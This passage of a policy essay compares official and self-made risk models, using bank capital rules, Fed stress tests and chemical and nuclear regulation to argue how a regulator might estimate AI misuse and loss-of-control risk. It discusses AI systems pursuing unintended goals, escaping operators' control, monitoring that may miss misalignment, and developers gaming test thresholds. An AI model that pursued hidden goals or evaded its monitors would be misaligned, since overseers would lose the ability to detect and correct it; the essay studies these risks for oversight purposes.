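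The simple public-access calculation is restrictive for developers. With a factor of 2 and a limit of $1 billion, it allows a downloadable model to add no more than $500 million of harm a year. Developers also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas a company that runs a closed service can tighten access when a filter fails or the official harm values rise. A regulator should therefore check the score before release and leave a margin for later improvements in the tools people build around the model.

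## One formula or each firm's own model: the record in banking

Developers of closed AI systems will argue that official factors don't fit them and that their own staff could estimate the risk better. Large banks made the same argument about their loans. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators that writes international standards, accepted it in 2004. Since then some banks have used their own estimates and others have used an official table, so researchers can compare the two.

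### One loan under three rules

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. For each loan,

capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

Under the standardized approach, the regulator publishes the risk weights. A loan of 100 to a company without a credit rating has a weight of 100%, so the bank holds 8 in capital. Under the internal-ratings approach, the bank uses its own model to estimate the chance that the borrower will default within a year, and a lower chance gives a lower weight. If the model gives the same loan a weight of 40%, the bank holds 3.2.

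The regulator still writes the formula that turns the bank's estimate into a weight. It covers losses in a year so bad that only one year in 1,000 would be worse:

capital as a share of the loan = share lost in a default × (default rate in the bad year − average default rate) × maturity factor

A bank gets the 40% weight by estimating an average default rate of 0.17% a year, which the formula converts to 4.96% in the bad year. If a default would cost the bank 45% of the loan, and the loan has two and a half years to run, the result is

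0.45 × (4.96% − 0.17%) × 1.49 = 3.2%

In the basic version of the approach, the bank supplies the 0.17% default rate and the regulator sets the 45%. In the advanced version, the bank estimates both. Small errors matter a great deal for safe borrowers. If the true default rate were half a percentage point higher, at 0.67%, the bank should hold 6.3, about twice as much.

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, which stops a bank that uses internal models from reducing its total requirement below 72.5% of what the standardized approach would give. A bank whose only asset was this loan would have to hold at least 72.5% of 8, or 5.8. The floor applies to the whole bank, so in a bank with many loans, a low weight on one can offset a high weight on another. The EU is phasing the floor in, and at the 2026 level of 55%, the one-loan bank would have to hold at least 4.4.

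### What banks did with the choice

The Basel Committee compared banks' risk weights in *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013), using supervisors' data on more than 100 large banks. Average weights differed considerably, but up to three-quarters of the variation came from real differences in what the banks owned. To study the rest, the committee had 32 international banks estimate the risk of the same governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but their estimates of each borrower's risk differed enough that a bank with a capital ratio of 10% might have reported anything from 8% to 12% depending on whose estimates it used. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio would have stayed within one percentage point of 10%.

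That exercise couldn't show whether the low estimates were wrong or whether the banks that made them had a motive. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses data on both, including German loan records matched with later defaults. German banks began moving to internal models in 2007, one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under internal models and others under the standardized approach. Under internal models, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted. Loans made under internal models also defaulted more often than loans made under the standardized approach, although their risk weights were lower.

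The financial crisis began soon after the change, so some of the shortfall could be bad luck. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans made under internal models, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the extra risk. The underestimates were also larger at banks that had more to gain from them.

Evidence from American banks is similar. Several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the same borrower's risk. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared these estimates and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. In an earlier version, the gaps in estimated default probability between banks' portfolios reached one percentage point, enough to improve a bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third. The low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates those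 banks charged.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found a similar pattern in trading. Under the rules they studied, a bank reported a daily loss that it expected to exceed on only 1% of days, or two or three times a year. When a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported level more often in the following quarter. Regulators punished this by raising the multiplier in the bank's capital requirement from 3 to as much as 4 once it had five or more such days in a year, but the penalty came later and the bank needed the capital immediately.

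Regulators approved all these banks' models and could check them against real losses, yet the banks still tended to underestimate risk when doing so saved them money. An AI developer using its own internal model would have the same incentive and face weaker checks.

### What a single formula gets wrong

The first Basel standard, agreed in 1988, did not use internal models. It gave nearly every company loan a risk weight of 100%, whether the borrower was a profitable utility or an indebted start-up. Suppose a bank earns 0.8 a year, after expected losses, on a loan of 100 to the utility and 2 on the same loan to the start-up. Each loan requires 8 of capital, so the bank's return on capital is 10% on the utility loan and 25% on the start-up loan. The rule made riskier loans more attractive, and in the 1990s banks responded by selling safe loans and keeping riskier ones.

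An official weight can also mislead a whole industry at once. From 2002, American rules gave mortgage loans a weight of 50% but top-rated securities made from mortgages only 20%. A bank that swapped $100 of mortgages for the same amount of these securities cut its required capital from $4 to $1.60. Many banks were holding these securities when they lost much of their value in 2007 and 2008.

An official AI model would encourage the same behaviour wherever it sorted systems into broad classes. In the cyber example, Anterola and colleagues give every public service with safety filters the same exposure factor for a given type of attacker. If that became law, a developer whose filters stop nearly all attacks would get the same credit as one whose filters barely work, so the best investment would be the cheapest filter that qualified. Basing the factor on a red team's measured results would largely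 avoid this. That is harder for the uplift conversion, because two systems with equal test scores may help attackers to different degrees.

The formula also leaves out what the firm knows. The Basel comparison suggests that this knowledge is useful, because banks' rankings of borrowers agreed closely even when their estimates of the level of risk didn't. Developers may likewise judge well which of their systems is more dangerous or which safeguard is weakest. The public body could use those rankings to decide what to test first, while keeping control of how the level of risk is estimated.

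### The American proposal of March 2026

In March 2026, US regulators proposed that the largest banks stop using internal models for credit and operational risk, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). Operational risk covers losses from fraud, lawsuits, system failures and similar events. A trading desk could still use an internal model for market risk, but only with approval and after passing statistical tests. The proposal set a comment deadline of 18 June but no effective date.

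Under existing American rules, the largest banks calculate their requirement twice, once with official weights and once with internal models, and must meet the stricter result. This amounts to an output floor of 100%, so the one-loan bank would have to hold 8. The law firm Debevoise reproduces the regulators' estimates for the nine bank holding companies that would have to use the new formula, in billions of dollars of assets after weighting for risk:

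| Type of risk | Official weights now | Internal models now | Proposed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 7,235 | 4,890 | 6,165 |
| Operational | – | 1,745 | 927 |
| Total, including trading risks | 7,673 | 7,362 | 7,820 |

For credit risk, the internal figure is about a third below the official one. Some of that gap is by design, because the internal-model approach rewards banks for holding safe loans, so the gap doesn't measure under-reporting. For operational risk, the internal figure is almost twice the proposed one. Banks' operational risk models draw on past losses, which for large American banks include huge legal settlements after 2008. An internal model therefore won't always give the lower number, especially when the firm has to count its own large past losses.

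The proposed formula leaves out that history. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains that the operational risk charge would depend only on a bank's volume of business, with a 70% discount for net income from services such as investment management. Two banks with the same mix and volume of business would hold the same capital against operational risk, even if one had paid billions in fines. Travis Hill chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies behind the proposal, and has doubted that a standardized formula can measure operational risk well.

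An earlier American proposal, from 2023, had a multiplier for past losses that could raise the charge but never lower it. That design would suit AI better. Serious misuse incidents would raise a developer's exposure factor, but reporting none would not lower it, because the developer's monitoring may have missed them.

One part of the credit formula also still depends on banks' own judgement. A company loan would get a weight of 65% if the bank's internal rating system classed the borrower as investment grade, and 100% if it didn't. For a loan of 100, that classification cuts required capital from 8 to 5.2. The 2023 proposal also required the company to be publicly traded, which an outsider can check. The new version relies instead on conditions for the rating system, including yearly independent validation and comparison with outside information. Debevoise describes this as a way to keep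 using the systems banks built for the internal approach without taking numbers directly from them. An AI rule would create a similar gap if it let developers decide for themselves whether a customer counted as "vetted".

Moving the model to a public body doesn't end the bargaining over it either. The 2023 proposal set mortgage weights 20 percentage points above the international standard. After a strong public reaction, regulators withdrew the whole package, and the 2026 version removes the extra 20 points for the largest banks. On its own, the new proposal would raise the main capital requirement of the nine holding companies by 1.4%. Combined with planned changes to stress tests and to the surcharge on the biggest banks, the proposal would lower that requirement by 4.8%. AI companies would presumably lobby over uplift and harm values in the same way. But outsiders can see when published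 values change, which they can't when a firm adjusts its own model.

### Banks can check their models against defaults

The American proposal keeps internal models only where results arrive fastest. A trading desk makes or loses money every day, so a year provides about 250 checks on its risk model. Defaults accumulate more slowly. Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers with a true default rate of 0.17% a year but claims a rate of 0.10%, which would reduce the capital it must hold against a loan of 100 from 3.2 to 2.4. It should see 1.7 defaults a year on average, but in about half of all years it will see one or none, which fits its claim. Over ten years it should see 17 defaults on average, instead of the 10 it predicted. If the defaults are independent, the chance of seeing 10 or fewer is only about 5%.

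AI regulators cannot wait for that kind of check. In the cyber example, the model roughly estimates that a system as capable as Mythos Preview would add one incident with more than $1 billion of damage about every 380 years. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, decades could pass before anyone noticed the error. AI catastrophes look much more like large operational losses than loan defaults, and the Basel Committee abandoned internal models for operational losses in its 2017 standard.

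Even for loans, regulators never let banks model the extreme losses that nobody can check. A bank estimates the average default rate, which it can check against years of data, and the official formula calculates the one-in-1,000-year loss. In 2017 the committee also stopped banks from estimating the share of a loan lost when a large company or another bank defaults, because such defaults are too rare to give reliable figures. Under the same division for AI, developers would supply test scores and safeguard measurements, and the public body would supply almost everything else.

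A bank's true view of risk is also easier to infer than an AI developer's. The interest rates in the German study hinted at what lenders really believed about their borrowers, but an AI developer doesn't charge a customer more because its system might help someone attack a hospital. A bank's shareholders lose money when its loans default, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. That gives a developer an even stronger reason than a bank to prefer a low estimate.

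Two of the research designs could still work for AI because they need no record of disasters. A regulator could give every developer the same description of an imaginary system, including its test scores, access rules and filters, and ask for a risk estimate. As in the Basel exercise, the spread would show how much the estimates depend on who does the modelling. The regulator could also copy Plosser and Santos by having several developers assess one real downloadable model. If a company rated a rival's model as more dangerous than its own model with similar scores, the regulator would know which estimates to examine. Neither comparison would show which estimate was right.

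### What an AI developer's own estimate looks like

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed internal assessments any developer has released. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, rests on eight main claims, including that unknown, severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

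Readers can't calculate a combined probability from those phrases because each phrase could mean a range of numbers. If "very unlikely" means a 1% chance that the misalignment exists and "somewhat likely" means an 80% chance that the safeguards work, the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.2%. If the phrases mean 10% and 60%, it is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%, which is 20 times as high. A bank examiner who disagrees with a default rate can put in a different number and recalculate the capital, but someone who disagrees with one of Anthropic's claims has to judge the whole argument again.

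In October, three researchers at METR, the independent evaluation group, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed with the company that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

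The reviewers had read the internal version, which contained examples Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator working from the public version would probably have given the monitoring too much credit, which in an official model would make the exposure factor too low. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions.

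METR's other reviews show how an internal assessment can reach a plausible answer on poor evidence. In its February report, Anthropic described the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development as "very low". METR (2026) examined the argument for this conclusion, which relied partly on a survey about use of the model. The survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. An official model with protective defaults would have counted the missing answer as a sign of possible danger until someone supplied it.

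For the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A trigger has to settle this sort of disagreement, and a company that sets and interprets its own threshold has a stake in the answer.

Outsiders can't easily judge who was right. METR had wide access to private data for a related study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for evaluators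 as a substitute for publishing such material, and says the company has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside checks can't do much until there is more evidence to check. Companies don't yet make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell good evaluators from lenient ones. An official model would help standardize companies' claims by making every developer fill in the same inputs. But it can't supply the missing method of measurement, so an official model of loss of control would be mostly empty for now, like the biological model.

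### Sole trigger, floor or benchmark

A public body can use its official model in three ways. If the model is the sole trigger, its estimate alone determines whether stronger safeguards apply. If it is a floor, the higher of its estimate and the developer's is used. If it is a benchmark, its estimate appears beside the developer's, but the developer's still determines the outcome. In the invented cases below, safeguards become compulsory above $1 billion of added harm a year.

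| Role of the official model | Official estimate $1.2 billion, developer's $0.4 billion | Official estimate $0.6 billion, developer's $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Sole trigger | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| Floor at 72.5% | No safeguards (the floor is $0.87 billion) | Safeguards |
| Floor at 100% | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Benchmark | No safeguards | Safeguards |

Using the official model as the sole trigger is the cheapest option to run, and a small developer wouldn't need risk modellers. Developers would also gain nothing from a low private estimate. The weakness, shown in the right-hand column, is that when a developer knows something alarming that the official model doesn't include, that knowledge has no effect under the rule.

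If the official model serves only as a benchmark, the developer's own estimate still reflects both its knowledge and its bias. Publishing both estimates would embarrass a company whose figure was far lower, and the regulator could require a written explanation for any figure less than half the official one. European bank regulators have run such comparisons for about a decade. The Basel Committee still decided it needed the output floor, so comparison alone probably isn't enough.

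The public body shouldn't copy the 72.5% figure itself. Bank capital rises smoothly, so a bank at the floor still holds most of the standardized amount, but a trigger for safeguards is either met or not. If every developer learned to report a very low figure, a 72.5% floor would work exactly like using the official figure as the sole trigger and raising the limit from $1 billion to $1.38 billion. The public body would have relaxed its limit by 38% and got no useful information in return. A partial floor would also bring back the problem of coarse official classes, since only the official figure would matter to a developer already at the floor.

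A floor of 100%, like the existing American rule for large banks, makes more sense. The developer's own estimate could then lead to more safeguards, but never fewer. A developer that thought the official figure was too high would have to persuade the public body to change it for everyone. The drawback is that a developer gains nothing by looking for evidence of danger, so the rule would need a legal duty to report known dangers and access for evaluators to investigate independently.

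The starting guesses in the cyber model aren't good enough for the official estimate to serve as a floor. A public body could first publish its cyber estimate as a benchmark, while capability thresholds determine when safeguards apply. It could make the estimate a floor once independent panels had set the uplift values and every pathway depended on a test score. For biology and loss of control, safeguards would have to rely on capability thresholds for longer.

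## Models the regulator runs itself, and whether to publish them

A bank looks up the official risk weights and applies them itself. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), also runs its own risk model for the largest American banks. Every year it simulates a severe recession, calculates how much each bank would lose, and uses the result to set part of that bank's capital requirement. The Fed owns the scenarios and equations, and banks supply standardized data. This stress test is probably the closest working analogue to an official risk model for AI.

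For most of the test's history, the Fed kept its full equations secret. Bank trade groups sued in December 2024 to see them, and in September 2026 the Fed adopted rules committing it to invite public comment on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. An AI regulator would also have to decide whether to publish its models. Publishing them would make them easier for developers to challenge, but could also let developers exploit them.

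### One cycle of the stress test

The first American stress test, in 2009, was an emergency measure to restore confidence in the banks. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who worked at the Treasury at the time, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that 10 of the 19 institutions had to raise a total of $75 billion. Since 2020 the result has set part of each bank's requirement through a formula:

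stress capital buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio + one year of planned dividends

Each term is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the buffer can't be lower than 2.5%. In an invented example, a bank's capital ratio falls from 13% to 9.8% at the worst point of the simulated recession, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.6%. Its buffer is 3.8%, on top of the 4.5% minimum that applies to every bank.

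The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the proposal behind the new rules, explains how the Fed gets these numbers. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) summarises the proposed calendar. A cycle runs like this:

1. Scenario. By 15 October, the Fed publishes a draft recession and takes comments for at least 30 days. By 15 February it publishes the final version, with paths for variables such as unemployment and house prices.
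2. Data. Banks file details of their loans and securities on standard monthly, quarterly and annual forms. The Fed estimates that 35 companies spend 757,696 hours a year on this. That is about 21,600 hours each, roughly the working time of eleven people.
3. Projection. The Fed runs 21 component models to project each bank's income, losses and capital over nine quarters.
4. Results. By 30 June, the Fed publishes each bank's projected losses and capital ratios.

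For most types of loan, the models use an equation much like the one for AI misuse:

loss in a quarter = chance of default × share lost in a default × amount owed

If companies owe a bank $20 billion, 1.5% of that debt defaults in a quarter, and the bank loses 40% of the defaulted amount, the loss is $120 million. The Fed tries to treat similar loans alike whichever bank holds them, and its principles include making projections independent of the banks' own. It also assumes that a bank's balance sheet stays the same size, so no bank can pass the stress test by promising to shrink.

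The Fed's treatment of missing data depends on why they are missing. A bank needn't file details of a portfolio that is too small to matter, and the Fed then assigns that portfolio the median loss rate of banks with larger portfolios of the same kind. If a bank files faulty data, the Fed asks for a correction. If the data are still too poor to use, the Fed applies a conservative value, such as the 90th percentile of other banks' loss rates or the 10th percentile of their revenue rates. It treats a single missing item similarly.

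An AI regulator would need a harsher default than the Fed's. The 2026 test covered 32 banks, according to Retail Banker International, so about three of them would have loss rates above the 90th percentile for a portfolio they all held. Those three could in theory gain by filing bad data. The Fed's examiners know these banks well and would probably notice. A new AI regulator would have less inside knowledge, so the 90th percentile of other developers' scores would be too lenient a default.

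### Should banks see the equations?

Before the lawsuit, the Fed published an outline of each model and a list of its main variables, and it announced the scenario each February. Barr compares full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". His best example is the "macro hedge", a short-term contract that some banks bought in the late 2010s to protect them in a deep recession. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely. They cut some banks' projected losses in the test by billions of dollars but made the banks little safer, because renewing them would have become too expensive as a real recession approached.

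In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), Barr adds that banks may all move into assets whose risk the models underestimate. They may also neglect their own risk management and rely on the Fed's models, which he calls a "model monoculture". The Fed can't make the equations secret again if publishing them turns out to be a mistake.

Academic research gives this argument some support. Marcia Cornett and colleagues found in 2020 that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks did in the quarter the test starts from, and that the increase later reversed. Falk Bräuning and José Fillat of the Boston Fed found in 2019 that large banks' portfolios had become more alike, as banks with poor results shifted their holdings towards those of banks with good results. The Fed hadn't published its full equations in the years these studies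 cover, and the macro hedges also date from that time, so secrecy evidently doesn't prevent gaming or convergence. Nobody knows how much publication would add to either, and Barr criticises the Fed's proposal for accepting that gaming will increase without estimating by how much.

American administrative law generally requires an agency to publish a binding rule in draft and consider comments before adopting it. The banks' main argument was that this duty also applies to the models because they determine a capital requirement. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, made this case in a joint letter with other associations. Barr accepts that the legal argument depends on the link to capital. He would stop using the test to set capital requirements, set buffers by ordinary regulation, and keep the test as a flexible tool for supervisors. Banking Dive reports that the Bank Policy Institute,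 one of the groups that sued, called his plan poor policy and inconsistent with the law.

Disclosure also has practical benefits. If a bank can't see the equations, it doesn't know how much capital a new line of business will require, and outsiders can't find mistakes in them. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, criticised the test's "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of any meaningful appeal.

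One recent correction shows both the value of challenges and their bias. In September 2025, the Fed agreed to recalculate Morgan Stanley's buffer after the bank asked it to reconsider. The Federal Reserve's methodology for the 2026 test then made two matching changes for all the banks concerned, lowering the assumed losses on certain loans and no longer treating highly rated governments as trading partners that might default. Both changes may be improvements, but they also tend to reduce projected losses. Barr expects comments to move the models only toward lower risk estimates, because banks will object when a model overstates their risk but not when it understates it.

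Perhaps few other people will take part. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records only five comments. An AI regulator should expect developers to find the errors that cost them money. It could pay independent researchers to look for errors that make a system look too safe in the official model.

### The rules of September 2026

The Fed published its equations, variables and coefficients in October 2025 and asked for comments. In February 2026, while still considering the comments, it voted to leave existing buffers in place until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). The results of that year's test therefore did not change banks' capital requirements. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' combined capital fell in that test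 by the smallest amount since the 2020 reform.

On 30 September the Fed adopted the final rules by six votes to one, with Barr opposed. It will seek comments every year on the scenarios and on major model changes, and will average each bank's results over two years, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Bao (鲍) reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that averaging will start in 2028 so that it uses only results from models the public has had a chance to comment on. Bao also reports that banks with large trading businesses will face two different market crashes each year, and that the larger loss will count. That should make it harder to prepare a portfolio for one particular crash.

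The Fed expects the changes to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging alone could have this effect. This year's average and next year's both include this year's result, so the change between them is half the difference between next year's result and last year's. If results vary independently from year to year, the typical change is half as large as it would be without averaging. But when a bank suddenly takes more risk, averaging also halves the initial increase in its capital requirement. An AI regulator shouldn't average test scores this way, because a developer's new system can be far more capable than its last one.

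The two sides also disagree about the overall effect on capital. The Fed expects no material change. Barr calculated in 2025 that the proposed models for loan, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion, if the Fed had used them in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed said changes to its revenue model would largely offset the increase. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new revenue model would draw on the industry's estimates, which banks would have a reason to make more optimistic. Nobody can settle the disagreement until the new models have been in use for several years.

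I would put more weight on the legal argument than on either side's forecast about gaming.

### Dutch chemical sites and American reactors

The Netherlands publishes the method and makes companies run it. Dutch rules generally keep homes out of any area where a person who stayed all year would have more than a one-in-a-million chance of being killed that year by an accident at a chemical site. Consultants once used different software to calculate the boundary of that area, and a government comparison found that they could get quite different answers for the same site. Since 2008 the rules have prescribed one software package, SAFETI-NL, and one manual of assumptions for many types of site, so two consultants with the same facts about a site should now get nearly the same boundary.

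The manual also sets the failure rates to use for tanks and pipes. Many of these rates come from studies from the 1970s and 1980s, and a well-run site generally gets the same rate as a badly run one. An old error in a failure rate can therefore misplace the boundary around every site that uses it. The government depends on a private company, DNV, for the software. An AI regulator that bought its risk model from contractors should make sure it owns the code and has staff who can change it.

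The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own risk models to check plant operators' models and to judge how serious a fault is without relying entirely on them. Idaho National Laboratory maintains the commission's models, which are called SPAR, for Standardized Plant Analysis Risk. Each one covers a particular plant and estimates the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core by combining the chances that pumps, valves and power supplies fail and that plant staff make errors.

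Suppose inspectors find that a pump was broken for a tenth of a year, and that core damage was more likely by 4 in 100,000 per year during that time. The added risk is 4 in a million, which is above the one-in-a-million threshold at which the commission increases its oversight. If the operator's more detailed model gives 0.8 in a million, the fault falls below the threshold. The two sides then have to argue about their assumptions, such as how likely the staff were to start a backup pump in time, and these arguments have delayed some decisions by months. But they argue about only a few named assumptions, and the commission can calculate the risk itself. It withholds the detailed models from the public for security reasons, though operators can review the model of their own plant.

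### One error for every developer

When every developer uses the same official model, a mistake in it affects them all. Barr cites as a warning the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed mortgage companies. Their regulator wrote the model into a published regulation. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had never updated the model's parameters and that the house-price scenario was too mild. The test greatly underestimated both companies' losses in the housing crash.

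For AI misuse, however, a variety of internal models offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose ten developers each have a system that needs stronger safeguards, and each developer's internal model has an independent 30% chance of wrongly passing its system. Suppose also that the official model has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, it passes all ten systems.

| Outcome | Ten internal models | One official model |
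|---|---|---|
| Average number of systems wrongly passed | 3 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one passes wrongly | 97% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten pass wrongly | 6 in a million | 10% |

In banking the last row matters a great deal, because the economy needs some banks to keep lending when others fail. For AI safeguards the middle row matters more, because a ransomware gang needs only one poorly protected system. Even if the official model were as unreliable as the internal ones, the chance of wrongly passing at least one system would be 30% with the official model, compared with 97% with internal models. Real internal models would also share some errors, since developers read the same research and all gain from low estimates.

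The last row still matters for AI. If all ten systems lack safeguards, customers have no safer product to switch to while the developers fix theirs. A shared error is also harder to notice, because ten conflicting estimates would show that something was wrong.

The public body can recover some of that warning by paying a second team to build a separate model from the same evidence. The second model would have no legal force, but a large gap between the two models would trigger a review. The Fed has done something similar with extra scenarios that don't affect capital requirements, such as high inflation in a weak economy or the failure of large non-bank firms. It also requires the largest banks to run their own stress tests. An AI regulator could run extra scenarios without publishing them, while keeping the binding model public.

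### What an AI regulator could publish

If the regulator uses the official model to decide when safeguards become compulsory, developers will make the same legal argument as the banks, at least in countries with similar administrative law. A regulator that wanted to keep the model secret would probably have to use it only as a benchmark. If the model is binding, the regulator can realistically withhold only some of its details.

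The regulator could decide whether to publish a detail by asking whether it would help a developer lower its official figure without lowering the real danger. The exact tasks in a hacking test would help, but the official cost of an attack on a hospital wouldn't, because the developer can't change that cost. The regulator also has to consider that attackers may read what it publishes, a problem the Fed can mostly ignore.

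| Part of the official model | Publish? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equations and harm values | Yes | Developers can't manipulate them, and outsiders can find errors |
| Uplift conversion | Yes, with coarser detail for biology | It largely determines who must act |
| Steps of a cyberattack | Mostly | Defenders and criminals already know the general pattern |
| Steps of a biological attack | Summary only | The details could show an attacker which obstacle to work on |
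| Current test tasks | No | Developers could train a system to fail them |
| Red teams' successful attacks | After a fix | Criminals could copy them |
| Results of checks on the model itself | Yes | They show how far to trust the official figure |

In its 2025 proposal, the Fed asked whether it should publish the results of its internal validation, the checks its own staff make on the models, but it didn't propose to do so. An AI regulator has a stronger reason to publish these results, because it will have hardly any real disasters to test its estimates against.

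If the regulator publishes the uplift conversion and stronger safeguards start at a score of 25%, developers have a reason to report 24%. The regulator should retest systems that score slightly below the threshold and check the whole industry's results for an unusual cluster there. Publishing a vague conversion wouldn't solve the problem, since developers would work out the threshold from a few decisions, and smaller firms would work it out last.

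Developers should still have a way to challenge the closed parts. As with the reactor models, the regulator could let a few security-cleared employees of each developer examine the biological values that affect their own system. They could dispute a value without publishing the reasons for it. Because a developer's employees could misuse the test tasks, an independent reviewer could inspect a disputed task on the developer's behalf.

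### Staff and computing

An ordinary laptop can simulate a ten-pathway model a million times in minutes. Testing AI systems costs more. If the public body tested 20 systems a year, running each one 59 times on each of three simulated networks with each of two scaffolds, it would need 7,080 runs. A successful run on AISI's hardest network cost $168 to $429, so at that rate the tests would cost about $1.2 million to $3 million a year. Longer tasks would raise the cost, and so would running isolated copies of the models on the public body's own machines.

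Staff would cost more than computing. The figures below are rough guesses for an owner that covers cyber and biological misuse and handles about 20 systems a year.

| Work | Full-time staff | Why it takes this many |
|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling and expert panels | 12 | Two fields, each with many pathways |
| Capability tests | 25 | Building new tests takes months, and old ones wear out |
| Safeguard and security checks | 20 | Filters need frequent retesting, and weight security needs inspections |
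| Independent validation | 6 | The people who check the model shouldn't be those who built it |
| Data checks, publication and appeals | 12 | Developers will contest results that cost them money |
| Work with intelligence agencies | 5 | Estimates of attackers need secret evidence |
| Total | 80 | |

The regulator would also need outside specialists. If a full revision covered 20 pathways, and each pathway took nine specialists a month of half-time work, their combined work would equal seven and a half years of full-time work by one person.

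The total of 80 staff is more than twice the 36 people in the European Commission's evaluation unit. At an assumed €150,000 per person, including overheads, they would cost €12 million a year, more than all the Commission's multi-year contracts together are worth. Recruitment may be harder than funding, because AI companies want many of the same people and can pay them more. Even the Fed, with its large staff of economists, may struggle. Barr doubted in 2025 that it had enough people to publish the models, answer comments and run the test on the new timetable.

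A unit of the Commission's present size could probably run one official model properly. Cyber misuse would be the sensible choice because it has the most data and the best tests. Contractors could build much of the model, but the unit would need its own modellers to question their assumptions, correct the code and defend the results when a developer appeals.

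## Hazards the official model leaves out

A unit that runs one official model, for cyber misuse, doesn't cover biology, loss of control or any other hazard. A larger unit would still miss hazards, because nobody can model every combination of attacker, target and method. Murray and colleagues concede that their scenarios leaned towards attacks that were already common. Their example of an attack they might miss is an AI agent using a self-spreading AI program against self-driving cars. They think the bias is acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months, because new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk, but a regulation usually stays in force much longer than that.

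The model's omissions matter more once it has legal force. A developer that must get its official risk estimate below $1 billion will spend its safety budget on whatever lowers that estimate. If a hazard the model leaves out then causes harm, the developer can point out that it met the official requirement.

American rules on chemical accidents can miss hazards that aren't on an official list. The EPA requires accident plans from sites that hold large amounts of any of about 140 listed chemicals. A fertilizer depot in West, Texas, had filed a plan whose worst case was a leak of ammonia, a listed chemical. In April 2013, ammonium nitrate stored at the depot, which was not on the list, exploded and killed 15 people.

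### Missing data, missing baselines and surprises

The official model leaves out some hazards, such as biological attacks, because the data needed to model them are missing. A regulator can cover this gap with a capability threshold for now, and it knows which missing data to fund research on.

Loss of control is harder to model because the basic equation starts from attempts by human attackers and subtracts the harm they would do without AI. When an AI system escapes its operators' control, there may be no attacker, and the harm without AI is zero by definition. The estimate would rest entirely on how often a system starts to act against its operators' wishes, which depends on its tendencies as well as its abilities. Murray's group expects its method to extend to loss of control but has tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

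No panel can estimate, one by one, hazards that nobody has foreseen. The public body can only make it more likely that somebody notices them early and has to report them.

In all these cases the official figure counts the missing hazard as zero, as EPA's programmes did with untested chemicals.

### Claude's actions on real websites

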